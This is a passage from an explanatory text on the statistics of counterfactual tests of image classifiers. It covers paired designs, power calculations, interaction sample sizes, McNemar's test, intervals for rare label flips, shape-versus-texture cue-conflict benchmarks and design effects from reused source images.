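| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.013 |

The correlation is usually positive, because a large cow in a normal pose gets a high output on both grass and sand, and a distant cow gets a low output on both. Subtracting one output from the other removes the variation the two versions share and leaves the variation in the effect itself, which no design can remove. A negative correlation would make pairing less precise than using separate images for each background, but this would require an unusual classifier for which the scenes that score highest on grass tend to score lowest on sand.

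*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance when two language models answer the same questions. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, it says the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This appears to be a mistake. Each score has a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the paper's own formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half of 1/6 and matches the factor 1 − ρ.

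The gain from pairing also depends on the analysis. Even if the pairs are perfect, computing a separate standard error for each ground and combining them as √(SE₁² + SE₀²) ignores the correlation ρ within pairs, so the interval will be too wide whenever ρ is positive.

### Planning for a width and planning for detection

A tester who wants to measure an effect can choose the half-width h of the 95% confidence interval, the distance from the estimate to either end. Setting 1.96 s/√n equal to h gives

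n = (1.96 s/h)².

With s = 0.3, a half-width of 0.05 requires 139 scenes and a half-width of 0.02 requires 865. Each scene has two images, so the first test uses 278 images. An unpaired test with σ = 0.3 in each group would need 277 photographs on grass and 277 on sand to reach a half-width of 0.05.

Sometimes the tester only wants to know whether there is an effect at all. The usual criterion is statistical significance at the 5% level, which for these tests means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the true effect has some stated size δ. The estimate has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Estimates vary around δ, and 80% of them are higher than δ − 0.84 standard errors. So 80% power requires δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

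n = (2.8 s/δ)².

The tester needs 71 scenes to detect an effect of 0.10 when s = 0.3. Rearranging the same formula gives the smallest effect that the tester can detect with 80% power from n scenes, which is 2.8 s/√n. With s = 0.3, this is 0.084 for 100 scenes and 0.153 for 30.

Detecting an effect takes far fewer scenes than measuring its size. With 71 scenes the half-width is 0.07, so an estimate of 0.10 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.17. The tester can say that grass matters to the classifier, but only roughly how much.

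*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a more general form of the power formula, in which the extra terms for random replies are zero for a deterministic classifier. In the paper's example, detecting a difference of 0.03 between two models requires 969 questions, and the paper suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The example uses a variance of 1/9, and using 1/12 instead reduces the requirement to 727 questions.

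All these formulas require a value for s before the test is run. A pilot can provide one, but a small pilot estimates s imprecisely. If the effects are normally distributed, the standard deviation from 20 scenes is typically off by about 16%, and n depends on its square. If s is 0.35 instead of 0.30, the test needs 189 scenes instead of 139. Without a pilot, the tester can use an upper bound on s. If the output is a probability and the factor only ever changes it in one direction, all effects lie between 0 and 1 in size, so s cannot be more than about 0.5. That bound gives 385 scenes for a half-width of 0.05.

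### Interactions need more images than main effects

Suppose a tester divides N independent images equally among the four cells of the previous section, and the standard deviation within each cell is σ. Each cell average then has a variance of σ²/(N/4) = 4σ²/N. The interaction adds two of these averages and subtracts the other two, so its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N. The main effect is half of a similar sum, so its variance is a quarter as large, or 4σ²/N.

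Without the "both" cell, each of the other three cells gets N/3 images. The effect of the cow is then the difference between "cow only" and "neither", with a variance of 3σ²/N + 3σ²/N = 6σ²/N. The last column below shows roughly how many images each design needs to detect an effect of 0.10 with 80% power when σ = 0.3.

| Quantity | Variance | Images needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect, four cells | 4σ²/N | 280 |
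| Simple effect, three cells | 6σ²/N | 420 |
| Simple effect, four cells | 8σ²/N | 560 |
| Interaction, four cells | 16σ²/N | 1,130 |

The full design estimates each factor's effect more precisely because every image contributes to both main effects. In the three-cell design, the "grass only" images contribute nothing to the estimate of the cow's effect. But the comparison is fair only if the interaction is zero, since otherwise the three-cell design estimates a different quantity, the effect of inserting a cow into a scene without grass. A tester who wants that quantity does better with three cells than with four.

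Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many images as detecting the main effect. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, so they need even more. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman assumes an interaction half as large as the main effect. This doubles the required precision and quadruples the sample again, to 16 times the original. A study with 80% power for the main effect then has 10% power for the interaction. Statistically significant results from such a study also tend to exaggerate the interaction, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true interaction.

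The figure of 16 depends on that assumption about size, as Gelman stresses in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the interaction needs 16 times as much data as the main effect. With effects of 10 and 30 it needs 4 times as much, and with effects of 0 and 40 it needs the same amount. The interaction of 0.30 between the cow and the grass needs about 13 times as many images as the cow's main effect of 0.55 and about 5 times as many as the grass's main effect of 0.35. For a classifier that gives the label only when both factors are present, the interaction is twice the main effect, so the two need equal numbers of images. Gelman's default assumption comes from medicine and psychology, where a treatment tends to work in much the same way on most people, and there is no strong reason to expect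 the same of an image classifier.

Some papers divide the interaction by two, which makes its standard error equal to that of the main effect. This does not reduce the number of images needed, because the interaction is halved as well.

In a counterfactual test, the same scene usually appears in all four cells. If every pair of cells has the same correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of every effect by 1 − ρ, so the interaction's variance is still four times that of a main effect. The correlations need not be equal in real classifiers. If a classifier adds its two cues on the logit scale, its interaction on that scale is exactly zero in every scene and has no sampling error, however much the main effects vary. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about the correlations, because four runs of the classifier give the interaction for each scene. The standard error can then be calculated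 from those values as s/√n, as for any other effect.

An interaction can't be inferred from one simple effect being significant and the other not, although this is a common shortcut. Suppose the estimated effect of a cow is 0.12 on grass and 0.07 on sand, from separate sets of images, each with a standard error of 0.05. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.07, which isn't significant.

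### Testing for label flips

When the output is a label, the effect in each scene is 1, 0 or −1, and the results of a paired test fit in a small table. Here are invented results for 100 cows:

| | "Cow" on sand | Not "cow" on sand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Cow" on grass | 62 | 12 |
| Not "cow" on grass | 4 | 22 |

The average effect of grass is (12 − 4)/100 = 0.08. If grass had no average effect, a label that flips would be equally likely to flip either way, so the 16 flips would behave like 16 tosses of a fair coin. This is the idea of McNemar's test. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, it computes

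z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

which is 8/4 = 2 here. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions are equally likely, is 0.046 by the normal approximation. Adding up the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.077. A compromise called the mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed split itself, and gives 0.049.

The choice of McNemar test version can decide whether a result counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed how often each version wrongly reports a difference at the 5% level, over 9,595 combinations of true rates and sample sizes between 10 and 100 pairs. The exact version averaged only 2.0%, which means that it misses real effects too often. The normal approximation averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, though never by more than 0.4 percentage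 points. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact version. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, describes the test for comparing two classifiers on the same data and says that the mid-p version is often preferred in small to moderate samples. The same arithmetic applies to a counterfactual test, which compares one classifier on two versions of the data.

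McNemar's test uses only the scenes in which the label flips. Twelve flips in one direction and four in the other give z = 2 whether the test had 100 scenes or 10,000, although the average effect is 0.08 with 100 scenes and 0.0008 with 10,000. The test also checks only whether flips are equally common in both directions. It would show little sign of an average effect when Dash and colleagues brightened faces, because the labels flipped about equally often each way. A tester who wants to know whether brightness matters at all should report the share of images whose label flipped.

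Often no label flips. If the true share of flips is π, the chance of seeing none in n independent scenes is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for π gives a 95% upper bound,

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this upper bound for drug trials in which no patient has had a given side effect. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 images without a flip, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% on the flip rate, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. If a classifier's label depended on the grass in one cow photograph out of thirty, more than a third of 30-image tests would show no flips. The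 tester needs 299 scenes without a flip to bring the exact bound down to 1%. Even that would not rule out changes in probability too small to flip a label.

### When the normal interval fails

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve, even if the individual values do not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this interval for language-model evaluations in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that it works with thousands of questions but is too narrow for the small, specialised tests that are becoming common.

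They tested the claim by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It missed more often with fewer questions.

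The usual standard error is calculated from the observed share of scenes in which the label flips, and it is 0 when that share is 0. The table gives 95% intervals for the true share, based on a test of 30 scenes.

| Method | No flips | One flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −0.031 to 0.098 |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.100 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.114 | 0.006 to 0.167 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0 to 0.116 | 0.001 to 0.172 |
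| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.001 to 0.112 | 0.008 to 0.167 |

The bootstrap draws new samples of 30 from the observed 30, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. It cannot produce a flip that the original sample didn't contain, and in the simulations it fell short much as the normal interval did. The Wilson interval contains every share π that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from π itself, so it doesn't collapse at zero. The exact interval keeps every share that a binomial test would not reject. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, at the price of being wider than necessary. (Its upper end for no flips is above the 9.5% given earlier because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.)

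A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each share is before the test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or the Wilson interval for a single share. For small samples, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a different prior, the Jeffreys prior. They also warned that the textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe "cannot be trusted".

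The choice of prior matters most when there are no flips. If none of 30 scenes flips, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of about 9%, while the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 6%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions here, and argue for a prior that reflects what is known. That is reasonable for a tester who has results from similar classifiers, and others can report both bounds.

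Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions, which is close to a paired image test. For small samples, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference much less often than they should have. These simulations favored their Bayesian method, which assumes the same distribution of true accuracies that generated the data. When they generated the data from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

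The same lesson applies to image tests that compare labels across 30 or 100 scenes. Label flips are often rare, and the normal interval is least accurate when they are. The Wilson interval suits the share of flips, but the average effect, which subtracts flips in one direction from flips in the other, needs a method for paired data.

The simulations covered only right and wrong answers, so they are less informative about probabilities and logits. If the effects spread fairly evenly around their average, an interval based on the t-distribution is adequate even for 30 scenes. It replaces 1.96 with 2.045 to allow for the uncertainty in s. The interval can be badly wrong when a factor has almost no effect in most scenes and a large effect in a few. Suppose that grass decides the output in 2% of scenes and has virtually no effect in the rest. A sample of 30 has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of missing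 all the decisive scenes. All thirty measured effects are then near zero, s is tiny, and the interval is very narrow and in the wrong place. Neither the t-distribution nor the bootstrap can correct this, and a plot of the individual effects will not reveal it, because the sample contains none of the decisive scenes. The only protection is a larger sample or one chosen to include unusual scenes.

### A precise estimate and a large effect

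Adding scenes reduces the standard error but doesn't make the effect any smaller or larger. With 10,000 scenes and s = 0.1, the standard error is 0.001, so an average effect of 0.005 is five standard errors from zero. This effect is highly significant but negligible for most purposes. With 30 scenes and s = 0.5, an average effect of 0.30 has an interval from about 0.11 to 0.49. This estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of its interval is more than twenty times the first effect. Ranking factors by p-value or z-score would still put the negligible one first.

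The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof that the classifier ignores a factor. With s = 0.3 and 30 scenes, an estimate of zero has an interval from −0.11 to 0.11, so the true effect could still be large enough to matter to almost anyone. To claim that a factor is unimportant, the tester has to say how small an effect would be unimportant and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is ±0.02, 865 scenes are enough only when the estimate is exactly zero. An estimate of 0.01 is half as far from the nearest limit, so about 3,460 scenes are needed. The interval still reflects only the uncertainty from sampling scenes, and a bias from the editing would shift it without widening it.

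## Factors that point to different classes

A cow and the grass under it both raise the output for "cow", so one output is enough to test them. Other pairs of factors favour different classes. In a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the outline favours "cat" and the skin favours "elephant". A factor that points to a class is called a cue, and a picture like this is called a cue conflict. Testers use cue conflicts to find out which of the two cues a classifier follows.

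### The margin between two classes

The natural output here is the margin, the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "elephant". It is positive when the classifier ranks "cat" higher and negative when it ranks "elephant" higher. The four cells are the same as before, but the two factors now push the output in opposite directions. Suppose that the average margins are:

| | Neutral texture | Elephant texture |
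| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral shape | 0 | −1.8 |
| Cat shape | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The cat's shape has an effect of +2.0 and the elephant's texture an effect of −1.8. There is no interaction, so the margin in the conflict picture is their sum, 0.2.

Two opposing effects can each be clear while the class they favor together remains uncertain. If each effect has a standard deviation of 1.06 across scenes and the two vary independently, 100 scenes give 95% intervals of 2.0 ± 0.21 and −1.8 ± 0.21, so the classifier clearly uses both cues. The effects nearly cancel when added, but their variances add, giving the net margin a standard deviation of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.15. Its 95% interval is 0.2 ± 0.29, which includes zero. Detecting a net margin of 0.2 with 80% power would take 441 scenes.

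If the margins follow a bell curve, "cat" scores higher than "elephant" in only 55% of these scenes, so even a precise average would not mean that shape prevails in every scene.

Using more scenes also doesn't stop the result from depending on the strength of the cues, which the tester sets when making the pictures. An editing program that made the elephant's texture an eighth stronger would change the texture's effect to about −2.03 and reverse the sign of the net margin. The result "shape wins" therefore applies only to the mix of cues that was tested.

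The classifier may also favour one of the classes even when neither cue is present. If the margin in the "neither" cell were −0.5 instead of 0, the conflict picture would have a margin of −0.3 and "elephant" would win, although the cat's shape still has the larger effect. The tester can correct for this by adding pictures with the roles reversed, an elephant's shape with a cat's texture. If the effects are the same size there, the shape's class leads by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and its average lead across the two kinds of picture is again 0.2.

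### The shape and texture test

The best-known cue-conflict test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a classifier that builds its answer from small local patterns, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CNNs relied more on textures than on shapes to recognise objects, although many researchers believed that they used shapes.

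The test used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were mostly skin or fur, and a "bottle texture" was a picture full of bottles. All four CNNs in the test classified all of these pictures correctly. A program for style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, then combined the photographs with the textures. Five combinations for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories made 1,280 images. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, because they contained no conflict.

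In their opening example, a CNN called ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 81.4% to "Indian elephant" for a patch of elephant skin and 71.1% to "tabby cat" for a photograph of a cat. For the cat with elephant skin, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

Ten people also classified the images, each shown for a fifth of a second. The score is usually called the shape bias (not a bias in the statistical sense):

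score = S/(S + T),

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. The CNNs scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. Its score was 81%.

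In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues instead filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the rest of the picture white. The CNNs were still biased towards texture, but less so. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because the outline and the filling don't separate shape from texture cleanly. Even so, a weaker bias is what one would expect if the score depends partly on how much texture the picture contains.

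### The answers that the score leaves out

Many answers match neither cue. The score discards them, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for people and CNNs alike. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same kind of images and reported shape and texture answers as shares of all trials. They trained several ResNet-50s, some with altered copies of the training photographs mixed in:

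| Alteration in training | Shape | Texture | Neither | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Rotation | 10.8% | 45.1% | 44.1% | 19.4% |
| Edge filter | 12.8% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| Random noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% |

With rotation, the classifier gave fewer shape and texture answers, and the score barely changed. With the edge filter, the score rose by 5.3 points, mostly because the classifier gave fewer texture answers. If texture answers had stayed at 48.4%, the score would have been 20.9%.

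Discarding answers that name neither the shape nor the texture changes the estimand. The score then covers only the conflict images for which the classifier names one or the other, and this set differs between classifiers. Suppose the shape is clear in 600 images and faint in another 600. On the clear images, two classifiers each give 200 shape answers and 400 texture answers. On the faint ones, the first always names the texture and the second always names some third class. The first scores 200/1,200, or 17%, and the second 200/600, or 33%. The second seems twice as inclined towards shape, but the only difference is that it fails to recognise some textures. Testing 100 times as many images would not change either score.

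The score is also less precise, because its standard error depends on the number of answers that count, not on the number of images. For the first ResNet-50 in the table, about 721 of 1,200 answers count, which gives a score of 19.5 ± 2.9 percentage points. If all 1,200 had counted, the range would have been ± 2.2. Both ranges are too narrow, because the images reuse the same 208 source pictures. More images can make up for the lost precision.

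One alternative that keeps every image is the difference between the two shares, here 11.7 − 48.4 = −36.7 points. However, a difference near zero could mean either that the classifier follows each cue half the time or that it recognises neither. Publishing all three shares would distinguish these cases.

### What the stylised images fail to control

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined the images, the score and the permitted answers. They argue that style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture, because it defines "content" and "style" by the internal features of a neural network, which need not match what people mean by shape and texture. They compared how accurately models recognise each class in the stylised images and in plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Classes whose shapes were easy to recognise in the stylised images tended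 to be easy in edge drawings but not in silhouettes, so style transfer seems to lose the overall outline. Accuracy on the stylised textures was also related to accuracy on the plain shapes, which suggests that some shape leaks into the texture. This evidence is indirect, because a class can be easy in two kinds of picture for unrelated reasons.

Style transfer also doesn't control how much of each cue survives. In one image, an elephant-skin texture almost hides a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is agreement no better than chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't identify the texture, answering with the shape may not reflect a preference.

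They object that the score ignores how often a model recognises either cue. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, the same as a model that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The first model recognises neither cue in 90% of images. With 1,200 images, its score is based on 120 answers and has a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.87, while the second model's score is based on all 1,200 and has an interval of 0.78 to 0.82. Only the width of the interval reflects this difference, and papers that report the score alone omit it.

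The restriction on answers can also affect which class the test records. The CNNs were built to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the test considers only 16 broad categories. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so the test records "cat", which makes it look as if the model recognised a cat. The restriction is reasonable because people in the experiment chose from the same 16 categories, but it makes the result a forced choice.

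Averaged over CNNs, Kim and colleagues report these accuracies on the conflict images:

| Permitted answers | Shape | Texture | Ratio of the averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All labels | 4% | 21% | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| Restricted labels | 20% | 30% | 20/50 = 0.40 |

The last column is a ratio of averages, not an average of the models' scores, and it exaggerates the restriction's effect on a typical model. In the list of individual results, the restriction raises ResNet-50's score only from 0.19 to 0.22, and the mean score of the 14 CNNs from 0.17 to 0.19. The two sets of figures can't both describe the same CNNs and images. A ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual scores, and with the restricted labels only InceptionV3 scores above 0.30, so the ratio could not exceed about 0.32 even if InceptionV3 had the largest possible weight. The restriction clearly makes models seem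 to recognise more, but it probably has little effect on most models' scores.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. For a shape image, their program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. In a study, 66 people identified shapes with 99% accuracy (kappa 0.98) and textures with 87% accuracy (kappa 0.80). The improvement may come partly from an easier task, because these people had to name only one cue per image.

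The new measure uses the model's ranking of all the labels. An image scores 1 if the correct label is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/100 if it is hundredth. The average score over shape images is the shape sensitivity, and the average over texture images is the texture sensitivity. Kim and colleagues still calculate a preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but they also report both sensitivities.

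The change of test alters the picture of several classifiers:

| Classifier | Conflict score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-9 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, mixed images | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-9 processes images in patches only nine pixels wide, so it can't use an object's overall shape. Both tests detect this known limitation, which is reassuring. The standard ResNet-50 has a strong texture bias in the conflict test and no clear bias in the other. The third classifier, trained partly on blends and collages of photographs, became much more sensitive to shape, though its conflict score fell slightly.

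The last row is the clearest example of a misleading ratio. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. Sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43, even though the conflict score of 0.74 looks like a large gain in the use of shape. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues compressed ResNets by storing their numbers less precisely, the conflict score rose as the models got worse and both sensitivities fell.

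Their evidence that REFINED-BIAS is the more accurate test is weaker. They tested four families of training methods that ought to promote the use of shape, and adversarial training, which they expected to favour neither shape nor texture. Their preference measure moved as expected in all five cases. The conflict score did not change significantly for two of the four shape-promoting families, but changed a lot for adversarial training. This check assumes that the expectations are right, and two of the families contained only three models each. The results also depend on the choice of categories. On categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four families showed a significant shift, but adversarial training did. The 95% interval for ResNet-50's shape sensitivity, 0.555 to 0.572, accounts for the sampling of images but not for the choice of categories.

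Each REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue, so the benchmark also no longer tests conflicts between cues. It covers the "shape only" and "texture only" cells of the four-cell design, but not "both". The two cells also use different objects, with hourglasses in the shape images and strawberries in the texture images. To predict how a model would respond to a cat in elephant skin, one would have to assume that the two cues don't interact and that sensitivities measured on some categories apply to others.

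### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* against forcing a model to choose between shape and texture, because it may follow the more conspicuous cue when the two conflict and still depend more on the other in ordinary pictures. They also point out that the stylised images spread texture over the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

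They therefore started from 800 ordinary photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt overall shape they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakened texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people classified the pictures, seeing each photograph in only one version and choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

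| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

(An appendix gives some of the same figures as plain accuracies. The difference would be small, because ResNet-50 with basic training had an accuracy of 0.954 on the originals.)

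Burgert and colleagues conclude that the CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came closest to people. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88% showed more dependence on local shape than on texture.

The comparison between columns depends on how thoroughly each edit removes its cue. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. These percentages come from different formulas, so they can't be compared exactly, but a cue that is half intact will seem less important than one that is mostly gone. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. Drawing only those edges over intact pictures, on an 8 × 8 grid, cut the basic ResNet-50's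 accuracy to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for full shuffling.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compares blurring images, which suppresses texture, with warping them on a grid, which suppresses shape. The two edits are applied at strengths meant to remove similar amounts of the information that separates the categories. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture. This is not a direct replication of Burgert and colleagues' work because the edits differ, but it does show that the ranking of the two cues can depend on how strongly the tester suppresses each.

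Kim and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues' test does not fully account for fine-grained texture, which fits the incomplete removal described above. They also object that the test still relies on ratios. This second objection seems only partly fair, because the ratios compare a model's accuracy with its own accuracy on the original photographs, not shape with texture, and Burgert and colleagues report them separately for each cue. Kim and colleagues also converted the results into a measure of shape preference and applied it to their training families. On this measure, training meant to promote shape appeared to shift the models towards texture (p = 0.025). This counts against the measure, though the same doubt remains about whether the expectations are right.

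### When to use each kind of test

A classifier can follow texture when texture and shape conflict without needing texture in ordinary pictures. Suppose that "cat" and "elephant" each have a logit of −1 without any cue, that a matching shape adds 2.0 and a matching texture 2.2, and that every other class stays at 0. An ordinary photograph of a cat gives "cat" a logit of 3.2. Without the texture the logit is 1.0, and without the shape it is 1.2. Either is still the highest logit, so suppressing one cue doesn't change the label. But in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, "cat" gets 1.0 and "elephant" gets 1.2. If the same values held for the two classes in every conflict image, the classifier would choose the shape class 0% of the time. The finding that ResNet-50 follows texture in the stylised images can therefore be correct even if Burgert and colleagues are right about ordinary photographs.

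Conflict tests suit a tester who expects the cues to disagree in use, as when a wildlife camera photographs an animal covered in mud. They also have a statistical advantage, because both cues are in the same picture and anything that lowers both classes' logits equally cancels in the margin. Geirhos and colleagues used conflict images partly for this reason. CNNs had done badly on silhouettes and edge drawings, but it was unclear whether this was because the texture was missing or because the drawings were unlike the CNNs' training images. The cancellation is lost when a tester records only labels and the strangeness of the picture leads the network to output a third class.

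Suppression is useful for finding out which cues a model's accuracy on ordinary images depends on. It needs no second class, so it works where mixing two classes would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues applied it to medical images, where most of the models depended heavily on colour, and to aerial and satellite images, where texture mattered more than it did in everyday photographs. Its weakness is that if the edit also damages other parts of the image, any accuracy lost as a result is counted as dependence on the cue.

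Neither kind of test can show which cue matters more if the edits are made at only one strength. It is better to make the cue-conflict version, each single-cue version and the neutral version from the same base scenes, at several strengths, and to report the margins along with the shares of shape, texture and other answers. If one cue matters more at some strengths found in real pictures and the other matters more at others, the classifier has no general preference, and a larger sample will not reveal one.

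## Images drawn from different sources

A tester can make a thousand test images from five photographs of cows by moving the cow, changing its size and pasting in different patches of grass and sand. These are not a thousand independent tests. If the cow in one photograph stands out sharply against any ground, removing the grass will have little effect in any of the 200 images made from that photograph, and another 200 would mostly repeat that result. The same problem arises when many images come from one dataset or one image generator.

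### What a few sources do to the standard error

Let S sources supply m images each, with every image in a version with grass and a version without. The effect in image j from source i is

dᵢⱼ = β + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here β is the average effect over all the sources that the tester could have used, bᵢ is the amount by which source i's own average differs from β, and eᵢⱼ is what remains for the particular image. The average over the whole test contains Sm independent values of e but only S of b, so its variance is

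σ²(source)/S + σ²(image)/(Sm).

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 between sources and 0.3 between images from the same source. With 5 sources of 200 images each, the standard error is √(0.01/5 + 0.09/1,000) = 0.046. With 100 sources of 10 images each, it is 0.014, although both tests use 1,000 images. Unlimited edits of the five source photographs would only reduce the standard error to 0.1/√5 = 0.045.

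The loss is easier to see as a number of wasted images. Let r be the correlation between the effects in two images from the same source,

r = σ²(source)/[σ²(source) + σ²(image)],

which is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 here. Rearranging the variance formula shows that sharing sources multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)r,

the design effect. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective number, the number of independent images that would be equally precise. The last column of the table shows how often a tester who ignored the sources and used s/√n would find a significant effect at the 5% level if β were zero.

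| Sources | Images from each | Standard error | Design effect | Effective images | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200 | 0.046 | 20.9 | 48 | 67% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.024 | 5.9 | 169 | 42% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 | 1.9 | 526 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it caps the effective number at S/r, which is 50 for five sources.

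Finding a new source image usually takes more work than making another edit. If finding a photograph and cutting out the cow takes as much work as making c edited images, the most precise test for a given amount of work uses m = √[c(1 − r)/r] edited images per photograph. With c = 25 and r = 0.1, that is 15. Beyond that number, it is better to find a new photograph than to make more edits.

### Reused pictures in the shape and texture test

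Each stylised image of Geirhos and colleagues takes its shape from one of 160 photographs and its texture from one of 48 pictures, so two images can share either source. If the texture pictures are used equally often, each appears in about 27 of the 1,280 images. If two images with the same texture picture have a correlation of 0.1 in whether the classifier gives the shape answer, the design effect is 1 + 25.7 × 0.1 = 3.57, and the 1,280 images are equivalent to about 359 independent ones.

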